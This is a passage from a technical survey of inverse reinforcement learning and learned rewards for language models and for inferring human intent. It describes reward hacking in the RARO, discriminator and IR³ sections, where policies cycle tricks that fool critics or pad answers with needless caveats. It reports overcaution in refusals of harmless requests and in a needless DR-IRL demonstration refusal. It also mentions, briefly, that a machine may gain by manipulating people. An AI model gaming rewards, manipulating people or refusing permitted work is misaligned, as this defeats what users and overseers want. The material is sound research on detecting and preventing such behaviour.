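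The number of possible responses is still a problem. Llama 3.1, a family of open models from Meta, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{51}$ ten-token responses. Most datasets contain one expert response per prompt, often just the final answer without the reasoning that led to it.

### Cloning, comparisons and demonstrations

Supervised fine-tuning is behaviour cloning for text. It raises the probability of each expert token given the expert's previous tokens. As with other behaviour cloning, errors can compound once the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

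Preference methods learn a reward from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and a reward model $R$ learns to predict their choices:

$$P(y \text{ beats } y') = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\{R(x,y') - R(x,y)\}}.$$

A lead of 2 points means an 88 per cent chance of winning. Developers usually fine-tune on demonstrations first, then fit the reward model, then train the policy to maximise

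$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this last stage. According to *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point at the cost of restricting what it can explore. Without enough restraint, the policy moves towards responses that were rare or absent in the comparison data. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetition, wordiness and exaggerated style among the results.

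A reward can also come from demonstrations alone. The policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi_R(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\{R(x,y)/\beta\}.$$

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ask which reward makes the expert's answers most probable under this policy. The gradient is

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\big[\nabla R(x,y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_R}\big[\nabla R(x,y)\big]\Big),$$

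which is the maximum entropy update from earlier, with a neural reward in place of feature weights. Each step raises the score of an expert response and lowers the score of one of the model's own. It resembles preference training in which the expert always wins, so nobody has to judge anything. That saves a lot of money, but the label is wrong whenever the model's response is just as good. A critic can also learn to recognise the expert's style and ignore the content.

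The systems below train the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares their rewards. In its standard form, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}.$$

Dividing by the standard deviation partly compensates for an overly accurate discriminator. Two responses with rewards of 0.001 and 0.0001 get the same advantages as two with rewards of 10 and 1. But if the policy already matches the expert and the remaining differences are noise, the division makes the advantages from that noise as large as those from real differences.

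### Rewards for steps of reasoning

*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, trains a critic to score the tokens in a chain of reasoning. The method, R-AIRL, is named after AIRL, but its critic is an ordinary classifier without AIRL's policy term, so the method is closer to GAIL with log-odds as the reward.

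The critic first trains alone for 250 steps. Then the following loop runs 400 times:

1. Sample eight responses to each prompt from the current model.
2. Label as positive the expert's responses and any model response that reaches the same final answer.
3. Label as negative the model's other responses, along with expert responses into which the researchers have inserted errors, such as a plus sign changed to a minus.
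4. Update the critic three times, using examples from the 50 most recent batches.
5. Turn the critic's outputs into log-odds, clip extreme values, average them over each response and take one GRPO step.

The replay buffer in step 4 keeps old mistakes in the critic's training data, and the extra updates help the critic keep up with the policy. Clipping made little difference. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 58 per cent both with a limit of ±5 and with no limit.

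The critic can score only the last token (sparse), every fifteenth token (interval) or every token (dense). The researchers tested all three on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), hard multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly on the first attempt. The last column shows results for reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer.

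| Dataset | Model | Fine-tuning | R-AIRL, sparse | R-AIRL, dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
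| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

Training with the verifier gave the best results in all nine cases. Sparse R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven, by wide margins on GSM8K and by less than two points elsewhere. Dense rewards were riskier, and on one model they produced a GSM8K score less than half that of sparse rewards. Fanconi and colleagues attribute this to the critic's errors on individual tokens, which make the policy's reward noisier.

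R-AIRL doesn't use a verifier, but step 2 serves much the same purpose by comparing the model's final answer with the expert's. If the expert's answer is correct, this comparison shows whether the model's is too. When the researchers removed it and labelled responses only by whether the expert or the model wrote them, a 3-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K fell from 56 to 31 per cent. The method therefore needs tasks with short answers that a program can compare, which are also the tasks where verifiers are easiest to build.

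The learned reward's more distinctive uses come after training. Choosing the response it scored highest out of 16 beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings. Dense rewards, which were poor for training, were good at locating mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into each of several correct GSM8K solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. With the best critic, the drop was within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent by chance. The inserted errors were changed operators and numbers, much like those in the critic's training data, so natural errors may be harder to find.

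### RARO: comparing two answers

Cai and colleagues address the case where the expert's reasoning is missing. Their method, RARO, shows a critic the expert's answer and the model's answer to the same question, without labeling them. The critic reasons in writing, then either picks which answer it thinks is the expert's or declares a tie. The same language model acts as the critic and answers the questions.

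Each round works like this:

1. The model writes 16 answers to each question, reasoning before each one.
2. The critic compares each answer with the expert's.
3. The model earns 1 point if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie.
4. The critic also judges a training set of pairs, half from the current round and half from a buffer of all earlier rounds. It earns 1 point for picking the expert and, on the maths tasks, 0.55 for a tie.
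5. A single GRPO step updates the model on both jobs at once, with a KL penalty. RARO leaves out the division by the standard deviation.

With these rewards, the critic earns the most on average by naming a winner only when its chance of being right is above 55 per cent. If two answers are equally good and ties aren't allowed, the critic has to guess, and the model's reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With ties allowed, equally good answers all earn 0.6, so none has an advantage and the policy doesn't change. After about 150 steps, the critic was declaring a tie roughly 70 per cent of the time.

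Cai and colleagues tested RARO on Countdown, DeepMath and poetry. In Countdown, the model must write an expression equal to 24 using four given numbers. DeepMath is a set of harder maths problems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Countdown and DeepMath, and how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the published one for poetry.

| Task | Model size | Before training | Fine-tuning | RARO | Verifier |
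|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0 | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6 | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4 | 39.0 | 49.1 | 55.8 |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2 | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2 | 5.9 | 25.0 | none |

On DeepMath, RARO trailed the verifier by 7 to 10 points. Fine-tuning was a weak baseline there because the researchers discarded the dataset's worked solutions and kept only the final answers. Training on answers alone teaches a model to skip the reasoning, which may be why the 7B model got slightly worse. A stronger baseline, which rewarded reasoning that made the expert's answer more probable, reached 49.3 per cent with the 7B model.

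RARO also learns more slowly than verifier training. Each step took 15 to 32 per cent longer, and it needed more steps on Countdown because the critic has to learn first. The critic is still useful after training. When the 7B model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic chose one by a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8 to 68.4 per cent.

The replay buffer contributed the most to the result. Without it, the 1.5B model's score on DeepMath fell from 41.3 to 35.4 per cent, about the same as with fine-tuning. The model cycled through a few tricks that fooled the critic, and the critic stopped detecting each trick as it learned to detect the next. After about 300 steps the critic's reward swung widely, and eventually its output was always a tie. This is a real example of the cycling in the toy game from the section on instability.

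Removing the critic's written reasoning lowered the score by 5.4 points, showing the critic one answer at a time lowered it by 4.4, and removing ties lowered it by 2.7. Using separate models for the two roles lowered it by 1.9, which is within the margin of error.

Poetry is the more interesting test because no program can check a poem. Rewards on poetry oscillated during training but trended upwards. Cai and colleagues say that the critic may prefer very different answers at different points in training. Its judgements were good enough to improve the policy, but they don't give a single stable standard for poetry.

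### Learning safety rewards first

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Reward Scaling for LLM Alignment* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) keeps reward learning separate from the final policy training. The method, DR-IRL, starts with 1,000 harmful requests in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy. A language model writes the demonstrations, each a few short reasoning steps followed by a refusal. A separate reward model for each category then learns to score these refusals above the model's own responses.

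That stage still alternates between reward and policy, as ML-IRL does, but DR-IRL then freezes the seven reward models and trains a policy on them with GRPO. It multiplies the advantages for each prompt by a weight that depends on how much the model's response differs from the demonstration and how clearly the reward model separates the two. The weight changes with the policy, but it is the same positive number for every response to a prompt, so it can't change which response scores highest.

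StrongReject tests how well a model resists attempts to trick it into giving harmful help, with scores from 0 to 1. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.41 before training, 0.47 after fine-tuning and 0.81 after GRPO with a conventional reward. The seven learned rewards raised this to 0.89, and the weighting to 0.94. The model's GSM8K score also rose, from 85.6 to 88.1 per cent. A single reward model for all categories did nearly as well as seven, at 0.92, and took about 100 GPU-hours instead of 120.

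On Qwen-2-7B, the learned rewards alone scored only 0.60, and adding the weighting raised the score to 0.88. It is hard to see why the weighting helped so much. The part of the weight that measures difference from the demonstration normally raises a prompt's influence by at most 46 per cent or lowers it by at most 32 per cent. The other part compares two averages of the same reward gaps, so it should usually be close to one.

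Cheng and colleagues report that their reward models ranked the demonstrated refusal above a model's reply 91.1 per cent of the time, about 10 percentage points better than a reward model from OpenAI. But they had trained the reward models to make this distinction, so the figure measures agreement with the demonstrations, not with people's judgement. The demonstrations aren't always good. One refuses to discuss the claim that rural children are less clever than city children, and gives a "language barrier" as a reason.

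### Freezing the reward or refreshing it

DR-IRL freezes its rewards before the final stage, while R-AIRL and RARO keep training theirs on the policy's new outputs. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct comparison of the two approaches on language models in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. They trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat from its written answers, with a discriminator's score as the reward.

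For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student, trained a discriminator on its responses for two epochs without updating the student, and then froze the discriminator. After about 300 steps of training against the frozen discriminator, the student was writing responses of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning alongside the student, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

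This is good evidence against freezing a discriminator trained on only one version of the student. Its training data included no rambling 1,300-token responses, so it never learned to score them low. A frozen reward trained on more varied failures might have lasted longer, but Ye and colleagues didn't test one. Freezing the policy's weights isn't complete protection either. According to *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), when one model repeatedly judges another's revisions, the scores can keep rising while the quality falls.

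In 2026, Ma and colleagues tried drawing half the responses in each discriminator batch from a pool of recent responses and half from new ones, while still training the policy only on new responses. This raised average win rates by 1 to 2 percentage points compared with using only new responses for the discriminator, with the same discriminator compute.

The pool makes the reward react less to each change in the student, but it also introduces a bias. In the earlier example, the teacher gives answer A 80 per cent of the time and answer B otherwise, and a discriminator trained on fresh responses scores the two equally once the student does the same. If the pool contains equal numbers of A and B, the mixed batch is 65 per cent A and 35 per cent B, and the ideal reward for A is higher by

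$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.65} - \log\frac{0.2}{0.35} \approx 0.77.$$

The student would then learn to overuse A. The bias fades as newer responses replace the old ones, which is a reason to keep the pool recent.

Updating a reward model helps only if the new labels are right. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) shows this in simulated environments, not language models, where the observed reward includes a bonus for unwanted behaviour. Where a reward model had already captured the true reward, freezing it was enough. In one environment where it hadn't, the agent exploited the frozen model. But a model that kept learning from the observed rewards would have learned to reward the unwanted behaviour.

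When the reward model learns from human comparisons, the student can corrupt the labels. If people mistake length for quality, fresh comparisons will train the reward model to score long answers higher. This can't happen in adversarial imitation, because every response the student writes is labelled as the student's. A few experiments favour refreshing the reward and keeping some old examples when imitating a known expert, but they don't settle whether to do the same when learning from preferences.

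### Inferring what a trained model is optimising

Inverse reinforcement learning can also treat a finished language model as the expert. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, compare a model's responses before and after preference training, and look for the reward that would explain the change. If the training reached the optimum of the KL-penalised objective, that reward is

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)} + c(x),$$

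where $c(x)$ is the same for every response to a prompt. With $\beta = 1$, a response that has become three times as likely scores $\log 3 \approx 1.1$ higher than one whose probability hasn't changed.

They estimate this from samples by training a network to pick out the trained model's response from a set of five, where the other four come from the earlier model. The network's scores are the recovered reward. Both models stay fixed, so the network's training target doesn't change.

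To test the method, they trained Llama-2-7B on five known reward models and then tried to recover each one. The table shows the rank correlation between the recovered and known rewards, how often they agreed on which of two responses was better, and how much their top-scoring tenths overlapped.

| Known reward | Rank correlation | Same preference | Overlap in top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-HH | 0.87 | 86.2% | 91.4% |
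| Ultra-RM | 0.89 | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| RM-Safe | 0.86 | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.88 | 87.1% | 92.5% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.81 | 83.8% | 88.9% |

The paper's introduction reports a correlation of at least 0.89 for every reward, but only one of the five reaches it, though the agreement is still high. New policies trained on the recovered rewards behaved much like the originals, and GPT-4 preferred their responses to the originals' 46 to 49 per cent of the time, where 50 would mean no difference. The conditions were unusually good because the researchers could draw as many samples as they liked from the model both before and after training, whereas we have no copy of a human expert from before they acquired their goals.

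Beigi and colleagues use the recovered reward to look for reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the designers wanted. A second network, a sparse autoencoder, breaks each score into contributions from features that people can label by reading the text that activates them. The researchers flag a feature if it contributes at least two standard deviations more than usual to responses known to be hacks. For a model that had learned to write too much, they flagged 22 features, including ones for restating the same point and adding needless caveats.

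The suspect features' total contribution was higher for a hacked response than for a normal one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 72 per cent for the original reward. Penalising those features in further training cut one model's refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while its refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hack, so someone has to notice a hack before the recovered reward can help explain it.

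## What demonstrations say about human intent

Beigi and colleagues could recover a language model's reward because they knew how training had turned that reward into behaviour. Nobody knows as much about how people turn their aims into actions, so inverse reinforcement learning has to assume a relationship. It usually assumes that people pick the best action, or that the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value. If the assumption is wrong, an algorithm can reproduce someone's behaviour perfectly and still infer the wrong aims.

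### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call the missing link a planner. It is a function $p$ that takes a reward $R$ and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's habits, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward fit the observed policy $\pi$ if

$$p(R) = \pi.$$

Their argument assumes the observer knows $\pi$ perfectly in every situation, so a shortage of data can't be the problem. The observer still sees only the planner's output. For any reward, some planner produces $\pi$, for example one that ignores the reward and always returns $\pi$. A commuter who takes the back road every day may dislike queues, or may like them and be bad at finding them.

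Without restrictions on the planner, a machine built to help someone therefore has to guess what that person wants. Suppose the machine recommends one of two roads, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. If it always recommends the same road, the person could lose 2 points. If it flips a coin, the worst average loss is 1. A theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which Armstrong and Mindermann apply to this problem, shows that no strategy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss.

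Watching the person in more environments doesn't help if the planner is unknown, because the planner can contain a different mistake for every environment. The earlier results of Cao and colleagues, in which more environments helped with ambiguity, assume that the observer knows the planner.

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Applying the planner to the reward gives $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$ itself. Some useless pairs come very close to this limit, because they add only a few lines to a program for $\pi$:

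- **Pure habit.** The planner always returns $\pi$, and the reward is zero everywhere.
- **Perfect rationality.** The planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the person does.
- **Perfect irrationality.** The planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the person does.

Choosing the simplest explanation also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner seek low rewards, the two changes cancel and the behaviour is the same. Control engineers do this harmlessly whenever they minimise a cost function instead of maximising a reward. But if a machine uses the reversed reward as the person's aims and maximises it, it will do what the person least wants.

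The last step of the argument, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture, is that any sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones. Their evidence is that human biases take a lot of detail to describe. For instance, irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, so a sensible explanation has to include judgements that aren't in the behaviour. The conjecture is plausible, but the problem of the reversed reward remains even if it is false.

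Other measures of simplicity do no better. Counting the program's running time still leaves the useless planner-reward pairs near the minimum complexity. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex rules those pairs out, but still allows an explanation that treats half of a person's behaviour as habit and the other half as perfectly rational.

### What could settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann's answer is to add normative assumptions, their term for assumptions about what counts as an aim or a mistake. These can't be learned from observation alone. One example is that people usually pursue what they value, which rules out the reversed reward. People often agree when they judge each other's aims and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

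The soft-optimal rule is a much stronger assumption. It rules out the useless pairs, but it treats every mistake as random. Suppose a driver always forgets that a bridge closes on Fridays, so every Friday they drive to the river and have to turn back. An observer who uses this rule will conclude that the driver likes going to the river.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes two ways to get a better planner: adding known biases by hand, or learning the planner from data. An observer can learn the planner from tasks where the reward is already known, such as a game with cash prizes, and then use it to infer people's rewards in other tasks. This assumes that the players want the money and that they make the same kinds of mistakes in the other tasks. In 2019, Shah and colleagues tried learning the planner and the reward in separate steps and ran into significant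 practical difficulties.

Evidence about the decision-maker's internal reasoning could also help. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand, and Bob is betting confidently. She may call his bet because she wants his money and her cards are good. Or she may be in love with him, want him to win, and call because his confidence suggests that he will. If Alice were a computer program, we could see whether she was looking at her cards or at Bob. But we would have to know what the program's variables stood for, and the equivalent is much harder to work out for a human brain.

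### How small errors in the model change the reward

Any model of the planner will be somewhat wrong. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows which errors matter.

The temperature $\sigma$ is the safest thing to get wrong, because an error there multiplies the whole inferred reward by a constant, which doesn't change which policy is better. This doesn't hold if the analyst has fixed part of the reward in advance. In the commuter example, we fixed the penalty for a minute's driving at 1. With $\sigma = 2$ instead of 1, the inferred penalty $w$ for a minute in heavy traffic is 0.72 instead of 0.55. If the back road then closes, the best recommendation changes from the motorway to the quiet 28-minute detour, which is better whenever $w$ is above 0.6.

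The exact pattern of noise may not matter either. If the observer uses the choice rule from the Bayesian method, the inferred reward still leads to the right optimal policy as long as the person takes each action at least sometimes and the best one most often. This condition allows for carelessness, but not for the driver who forgets the bridge every Friday. If the observer assumes that people always choose optimally, Skalse and Abate find no kind of error that is safe.

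Errors in the discount factor can be much more serious. Suppose Anna and Ben are each deciding whether to take an evening course. Anna dislikes classes but wants the certificate. Ben enjoys classes but dreads the extra duties he would have at work afterwards. Both apply a discount factor of 0.92 to next year's rewards.

| Person | Reward this year | Reward next year | Total at 0.92 | Total at 0.90 |
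|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | −100 | 110 | 1.2 | −1.0 |
| Ben | 84 | −90 | 1.2 | 3.0 |

They behave identically, each enrolling about 77 per cent of the time if $\sigma = 1$. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.90 will therefore conclude that the course is worth taking for both. But at 0.90, staying at home is the better choice under Anna's true reward.

Skalse and Abate prove that errors like this are possible however close the assumed discount factor is to the real one. They measure the distance between two rewards after removing differences that don't affect decisions, such as potential shaping and scale. A distance of 0 means the rewards rank all policies the same way, and 1 means they are opposites. Any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a distance of at least 0.5.

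This is a worst case, which needs large rewards that almost cancel out. If Anna's rewards were −8 and 10, her total would be 1.2 at 0.92 and 1.0 at 0.90, and the error would hardly matter. The theorem rules out a general guarantee, but we can't use it to estimate how large a typical error is.

The same holds for the dynamics. In one of Skalse and Abate's examples, an agent on a slippery grid tries to move right and is equally likely to end up directly to the right, up and to the right, or down and to the right. One possible reward gives 1 for each outcome, while another gives −1 for moving directly right and 2 for each diagonal move, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, the agent behaves the same way under both rewards on the slippery grid. On a grid where it never slips, the agent would go right under the first reward and left under the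 second.

Small errors in the observed policy can also reverse the inferred reward, but Skalse and Abate's proof relies on people who are almost indifferent. If a commuter takes the back road on 50.5 per cent of days and we estimate 49.5, we get their very weak preference backwards. For a commuter who takes it on 80 per cent of days, an error of one percentage point changes $w$ by less than 0.01.

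### Mistakes can be informative

Experiments with simulated people suggest that the choice of planner also matters in practice. *Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming people are rational can produce worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour and keeping the prior. But an observer who models the irrationality correctly gets extra information about the reward from it.

Suppose someone can have a treat now, worth between 0 and 8, or wait for something worth 9 after discounting. A rational person always waits, so an observer learns nothing from the choice about how much they like the treat. A person who gives later rewards only half their proper weight values the later reward at 4.5 instead of 9, and takes the treat if it is worth more than that. An observer who knows about this bias can therefore tell from the choice whether the treat is worth more or less than 4.5.

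Suppose the treat is worth 5 to the biased person, so they take it. An observer who assumes soft-optimal choices with $\sigma = 1$ would raise their estimate from the prior mean of 4 to about 7. The observer's error would grow from 1 to 2.

### What the expert saw and the record lacks

An expert's correct decisions can look like mistakes when the record omits something the expert knew. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026) give a medical example in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the dataset leaves out blood pressure, a standard method infers a reward that favours B and treats the doctors' choices of A as mistakes. A hospital that maximised this reward would give everyone B.

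Economists routinely assume that the decision-maker knows things the record lacks, as Rust did with Zurcher's bus engines. Benac and colleagues try to measure how much is missing. They first fit a single reward $r(x,a)$ to the recorded information $x$ and freeze it. Then they allow a separate adjustment for each patient $n$:

$$r_n(x,a) = r(x,a) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

Each $\mu_k$ is a location in the space of recorded information, and $\kappa$ decreases with distance from it, so each coefficient $z_{n,k,a}$ changes the reward for action $a$ only near $\mu_k$. The method searches for small coefficients that make the expert's actions look nearly optimal. The average total size of these coefficients estimates how much is missing.

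| Task | What the observer sees | Actions matched before adjustment | Actions matched after adjustment | Size of adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, one hidden fact | Position | 67.9% | 99.6% | 1.2 |
| Navigation, one hidden fact affecting two turns | Position | 59.6% | 98.4% | 1.1 |
| Navigation, two hidden facts | Position | 59.4% | 97.1% | 2.7 |
| Simulated cancer treatment | All but one feature | 93.7% | 97.7% | 0.54 |
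| Simulated cancer treatment | Time only | 87.9% | 96.3% | 1.65 |
| Intensive care for low blood pressure | All recorded features | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |
| Intensive care for low blood pressure | Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |

The navigation percentages cover only the places where the hidden facts matter. In every task, hiding more useful information led to a larger adjustment. Adding features with little bearing on treatment to the intensive-care data barely changed the adjustment.

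The improvement in matching is less impressive than it looks, because the intensive-care model has 120 coefficients for each patient's stay, and the method fits them to the same treatments it then has to match. The adjustment also changes the reward, not the recorded information, so the method would still indicate missing information if doctors had different aims for different patients. Benac and colleagues can interpret the result as missing information only because they assume that all the doctors share one reward and act almost optimally, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

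### Demonstrators who are still learning

Most methods assume that the expert's policy stays the same throughout the demonstrations, but people's behavior changes as they learn. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) found that this change can make their preferences easier to infer.

In their simplest example, action A produces an apple and action B a banana, but sometimes the outcomes are switched. If the switch happens half the time, the actions make no difference, so an experienced person chooses at random and reveals nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner doesn't know this, so if they try A, get an apple and choose A again, they probably like apples.

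Giles and Chan also built a small problem with four rewards that differed only by potential shaping, so an observer couldn't use an experienced demonstrator's choices to distinguish them. When the demonstrator was still learning and chose fairly consistently, the observer became almost certain of the correct reward.

The extra information depends on knowing what the learner expected at the start. Giles and Chan's simulated learners begin by valuing every action at zero. Someone who expected far more than an apple might be disappointed and switch to B, even though they like apples. If we don't know a real person's initial expectations, different rewards can again explain the same behaviour.

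On a 25-cell grid with 25 possible rewards, learners revealed more about the reward than experienced demonstrators when choices were noisy, but less when choices were consistent. After 181 demonstrations, an observer who mistook a learner for an experienced demonstrator, or the reverse, gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the initial 4 per cent. Observers who knew the person was learning but had some details of the learning rule wrong usually still did well. Letting people practise before recording them avoids much of the problem.

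Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, infer the reward from the changes themselves. They assume that the learner repeatedly adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its return fastest. If $u_t$ is the vector of policy parameters at step $t$, $\alpha_t$ the step size and $\mu$ the feature expectations, the reward weights are those that best explain the observed steps:

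$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_t \big\| u_{t+1} - u_t - \alpha_t \nabla\mu(u_t)\, w \big\|^2.$$

This is an ordinary least-squares problem, which usually has an exact solution. Suppose a new commuter starts by taking each road half the time, and after one step of size 1 takes the back road on 59 per cent of days. The log-odds of taking the back road have risen by 0.35. At 50–50, a step of size 1 raises them by a quarter of the difference in reward, so $0.25(8w - 3) = 0.35$ and $w$ is about 0.55. A method that treated 59 per cent as the commuter's settled behaviour would estimate $w$ at about 0.42.

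If the step size was 0.5, however, the same change implies a $w$ of about 0.73. Ramponi and colleagues can estimate the step sizes from the data, but doubling every weight and halving every step size fits the data equally well, so the data can't determine the overall scale of the reward.

In practice, the observer also has to reconstruct each policy from a few trajectories. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents*, Sivakumar, Shen and colleagues (2024) pool trajectories from neighbouring points in training. Larger pools provide more data but mix policies that differ more. Their method allows a neural-network reward, but it assumes that the learner's step size is small and known, and nobody has measured a commuter's step size.

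### Letting the person teach

A person who knows that a machine is watching can change how they act. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot starts with a probability for each possible reward and updates these probabilities as it watches the person act.

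This setup also specifies that the robot should serve the person's aims. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring that person coffee, not to get coffee for itself.

In one example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1. The person goes first and can make two items in any combination. The robot can then make 90 of one item or 50 of each.

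Suppose $\theta = 0.51$. A person acting as if the robot weren't there would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that $\theta$ is above one half and make 90 paperclips, for a total of 46.92. If the person instead makes one of each, their own turn is worth only 1.00, but a robot that expects expert behaviour will conclude that $\theta$ is one half and make 50 of each, which brings the total to 51. Making one of each is the better demonstration whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

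The most efficient way to do a task is not always the best way to demonstrate it, so people trying to teach may break the assumption that demonstrations are optimal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this in a navigation task with two areas of high reward. An expert's route taught the robot where the highest reward was but little else, while a route designed for teaching visited both areas.

Such games are difficult to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the robot needs to track only the current state and its probabilities for the possible rewards, but the standard approach still has to consider every rule that assigns an action to each possible reward. With 3 actions and 10 possible rewards, there are 59,049 such rules. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) presents a method that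 avoids this exponential growth by using the fact that the person knows everything relevant. The method also works with people who aren't fully rational, and in the larger problems it can solve, the simulated person still teaches the robot.

Even when the person cooperates, the robot needs a planner, a model of how the person chooses what to demonstrate. If that model is wrong, the robot can become confident in the wrong reward. In the paperclip game, someone who makes one of each for variety would mislead it. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that a machine that is uncertain about the reward and maximises its expected value may gain by manipulating people into behaving as though they had aims that are easier to satisfy.

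The assumption of a shared reward also fails in many everyday situations. A driver and a pedestrian at a crossing both want to avoid a collision, but they are going to different places. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets the two rewards differ in any way. The algorithm infers the other party's reward from their interactions while improving its own policy, which is another form of joint training.

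### Testing a reward from joint training

Joint training adds another reason to doubt that the learned reward describes the person's aims. A discriminator learns from the mistakes its own learner makes. Suppose two learners imitate the same driver, and one brakes too hard for a while as the other drifts to the left. The first discriminator learns to penalise hard braking and the second to penalise drifting, and neither gives reliable scores for the mistake missing from its training data. Both learners may end up driving well, but their rewards depend partly on the mistakes each made during training. Keeping old mistakes in the training data, as R-AIRL and RARO do, helps the policy but doesn't remove this dependence.

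Good imitation therefore doesn't show that a method has found the person's intent. The table compares three rewards that joint training could produce for the commuter, along with a policy that takes the back road on 80 per cent of days. In the last column, worse traffic has added four minutes of queueing to the back road.

| Final reward | Original policy takes the back road | New policy, same roads | New policy, worse traffic |
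|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes and queues, $w = 0.55$ | 80% | 80% | 1% |
| Logarithm of the commuter's choice probabilities | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| The same for every action, as in GAIL | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Retraining from scratch, the test that GAIL's frozen rewards failed, detects the constant reward but not the second reward, which is the trivial estimator from the section on ambiguity.

Changing the dynamics exposes that one too. In a simulator, researchers can compare the new policy's score with that of a policy trained on the true reward. With people there is no true reward to consult, so the observer should predict what the person will do under new conditions and then watch them. The candidate rewards must imply different behavior under those conditions.

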